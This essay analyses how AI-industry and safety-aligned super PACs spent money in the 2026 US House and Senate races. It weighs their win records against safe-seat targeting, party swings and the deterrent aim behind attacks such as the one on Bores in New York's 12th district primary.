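AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan. Less than a week before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, the ones that could decide control of Congress. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

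A seat that is safe for one party can still have a close primary. The November general election in New York's 12th was never in doubt, but the margin in the June primary was 4 points. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on races whose outcome was uncertain. The usual advice is to work on close contests, so their primary spending followed it much more than their general-election spending did.

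### Winning where the candidate would have won anyway

After the New York primary, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed in decided primaries had won. So had 10 of Public First's 11, all but Bores. These figures are weak evidence of either group's influence, because a group can build an excellent record by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, though Fairshake's finances are separate from the AI groups'. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If the favourites were certain to win and the competitive races were coin tosses, a group with no influence would have expected 83 wins out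 of 92, one fewer than Fairshake got.

White's widely quoted total of $250 million also combines AI and crypto spending. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of it, including more than $64 million on one Ohio Senate race, which they lost. About $92 million of the combined money went to competitive general-election races, most of it from crypto groups. AI groups mostly stayed out of those races.

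The AI groups' own results in competitive seats come from the race-by-race list in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The list covers the twelve competitive races that had a winner by the morning after the election, and AI groups spent money on nine of them. A race counts as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, called it a toss-up or gave one side only a slight advantage.

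| Race | AI group and amount | Side it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network, $4.1–4.8 million depending on the count | For Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
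| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2 | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | For Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1 | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Won |
| Colorado 8 | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
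| Colorado 8 | You Can Push Back, $977,000 in the primary | For Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

About three-quarters of this money backed the losing side, but party explains nearly all of that result. Every losing candidate it backed was a Republican, while only one of the four winners, Ricketts, was. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night. A national swing moves many close races in the same direction, so these results are far from eleven separate tests of what AI money can do. Some of the primary money had also achieved its immediate purpose, since Marques and Buckhout won their nominations.

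South Carolina's result is the easiest to over-interpret, because it doesn't show whether the AI industry's support helped or hurt Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The industry's support may have cost Graham votes by making the nickname stick, or it may have won her votes and narrowed her loss.

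### When the seat is not the target

Supporters of the networks' strategy can reply that these records measure the wrong thing. Sledge writes that the AI groups took their method from Fairshake, which is to build a very large fund, punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and give money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) likewise describes the spending as partly a way of sending a message. On this view, the pivotal point is what legislators later do about AI, and elections are only a means of influencing that.

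Spending on safe seats makes sense for a group that wants loyalty from legislators. In a hypothetical close race, $500,000 raises a friendly candidate's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. That candidate would vote for a pre-emption clause and the rival would vote against it, so the money also raises the chance of a yes vote by 1 point. Spending the same sum on a member who is certain to win would have twice the effect on the vote if it made that member 2 points more likely to vote yes.

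Pro-AI groups tend to back members of Congress who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether their money changes votes. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) names Ritchie Torres of New York as the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from these groups. Newsweek scores his record at 3.4 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The money could be buying his support, or it could be going to him because he already supported AI. If he would have voted the same way anyway, the money has no effect on his votes.

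A group that wants to deter politicians would choose different targets from one that wants to change who wins a seat. Neyman argued in April that Leading the Future targeted Bores not to lower his chances but because he was an underdog, so it could take credit when he lost and frighten other politicians away from AI safety. If 100 members of Congress each become 1 percentage point less likely to vote for a safety bill, the bill loses one vote on average. A drop of 5 percentage points would lose it five votes, which matters far more than one seat. The attack could therefore be worthwhile for the group even if it slightly improved the candidate's chances.

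Neyman expected legislators to draw opposite lessons from a 1% win and a 1% loss, even though the two results would be almost the same evidence about the power of the advertisements. A Bores victory would have made Leading the Future look weak to everyone it hoped to frighten. On this account, the group's attack made the primary more pivotal than the 1 in 5,000 figure suggests.

### Did the threat work?

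The best evidence that the strategy worked comes from before the primary. Neyman's contacts in Washington said that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid positions in favour of AI safety, for fear of becoming the next target. This account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but it describes exactly the effect the strategy depended on.

Bores lost the primary, as Leading the Future wanted, but his defeat didn't offer much of a lesson. He came within 4 points of Lasher, who promised in his victory speech that neither AI company would influence how he protected children. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Hochul, which is enough to explain the result without the advertisements. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the safety advocate Nathan Calvin noted that Leading the Future did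 not celebrate and took this as a sign that it knew it was not responsible for the result. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article.

The industry's spending did not deter every other politician. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, made the industry's money a theme of his campaign and won a seat in the state senate. Illinois enacted its law on advanced models in July, a month after Bores lost. The FRONTIER Act gained sponsors from both parties the same month, but that is weaker evidence because Leading the Future also wants a single national standard.

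Public First's $15 million may have weakened the threat as well. Kovacevich, of a technology trade group, thought Bores's backers wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They failed, but they showed other legislators that a sponsor of an AI safety law who comes under attack can expect about two dollars of help for every dollar of opposition. Public First could not have afforded to do the same in many districts.

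By October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The campaign-finance experts Sledge interviewed thought Leading the Future had retreated to safe seats in the autumn because it realised how unpopular its cause had become. The retreat may also have been a plan to buy loyalty.

The threat probably made some members of Congress more cautious in the spring and had lost much of its force by November. This judgement is uncertain because there is no record of the bills that members were afraid to introduce, and a fund that deters them effectively doesn't have to spend its money. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million. Better evidence would be whether members who face a serious primary challenge in 2028 sponsor fewer AI safety bills in the new Congress than similar members who don't.
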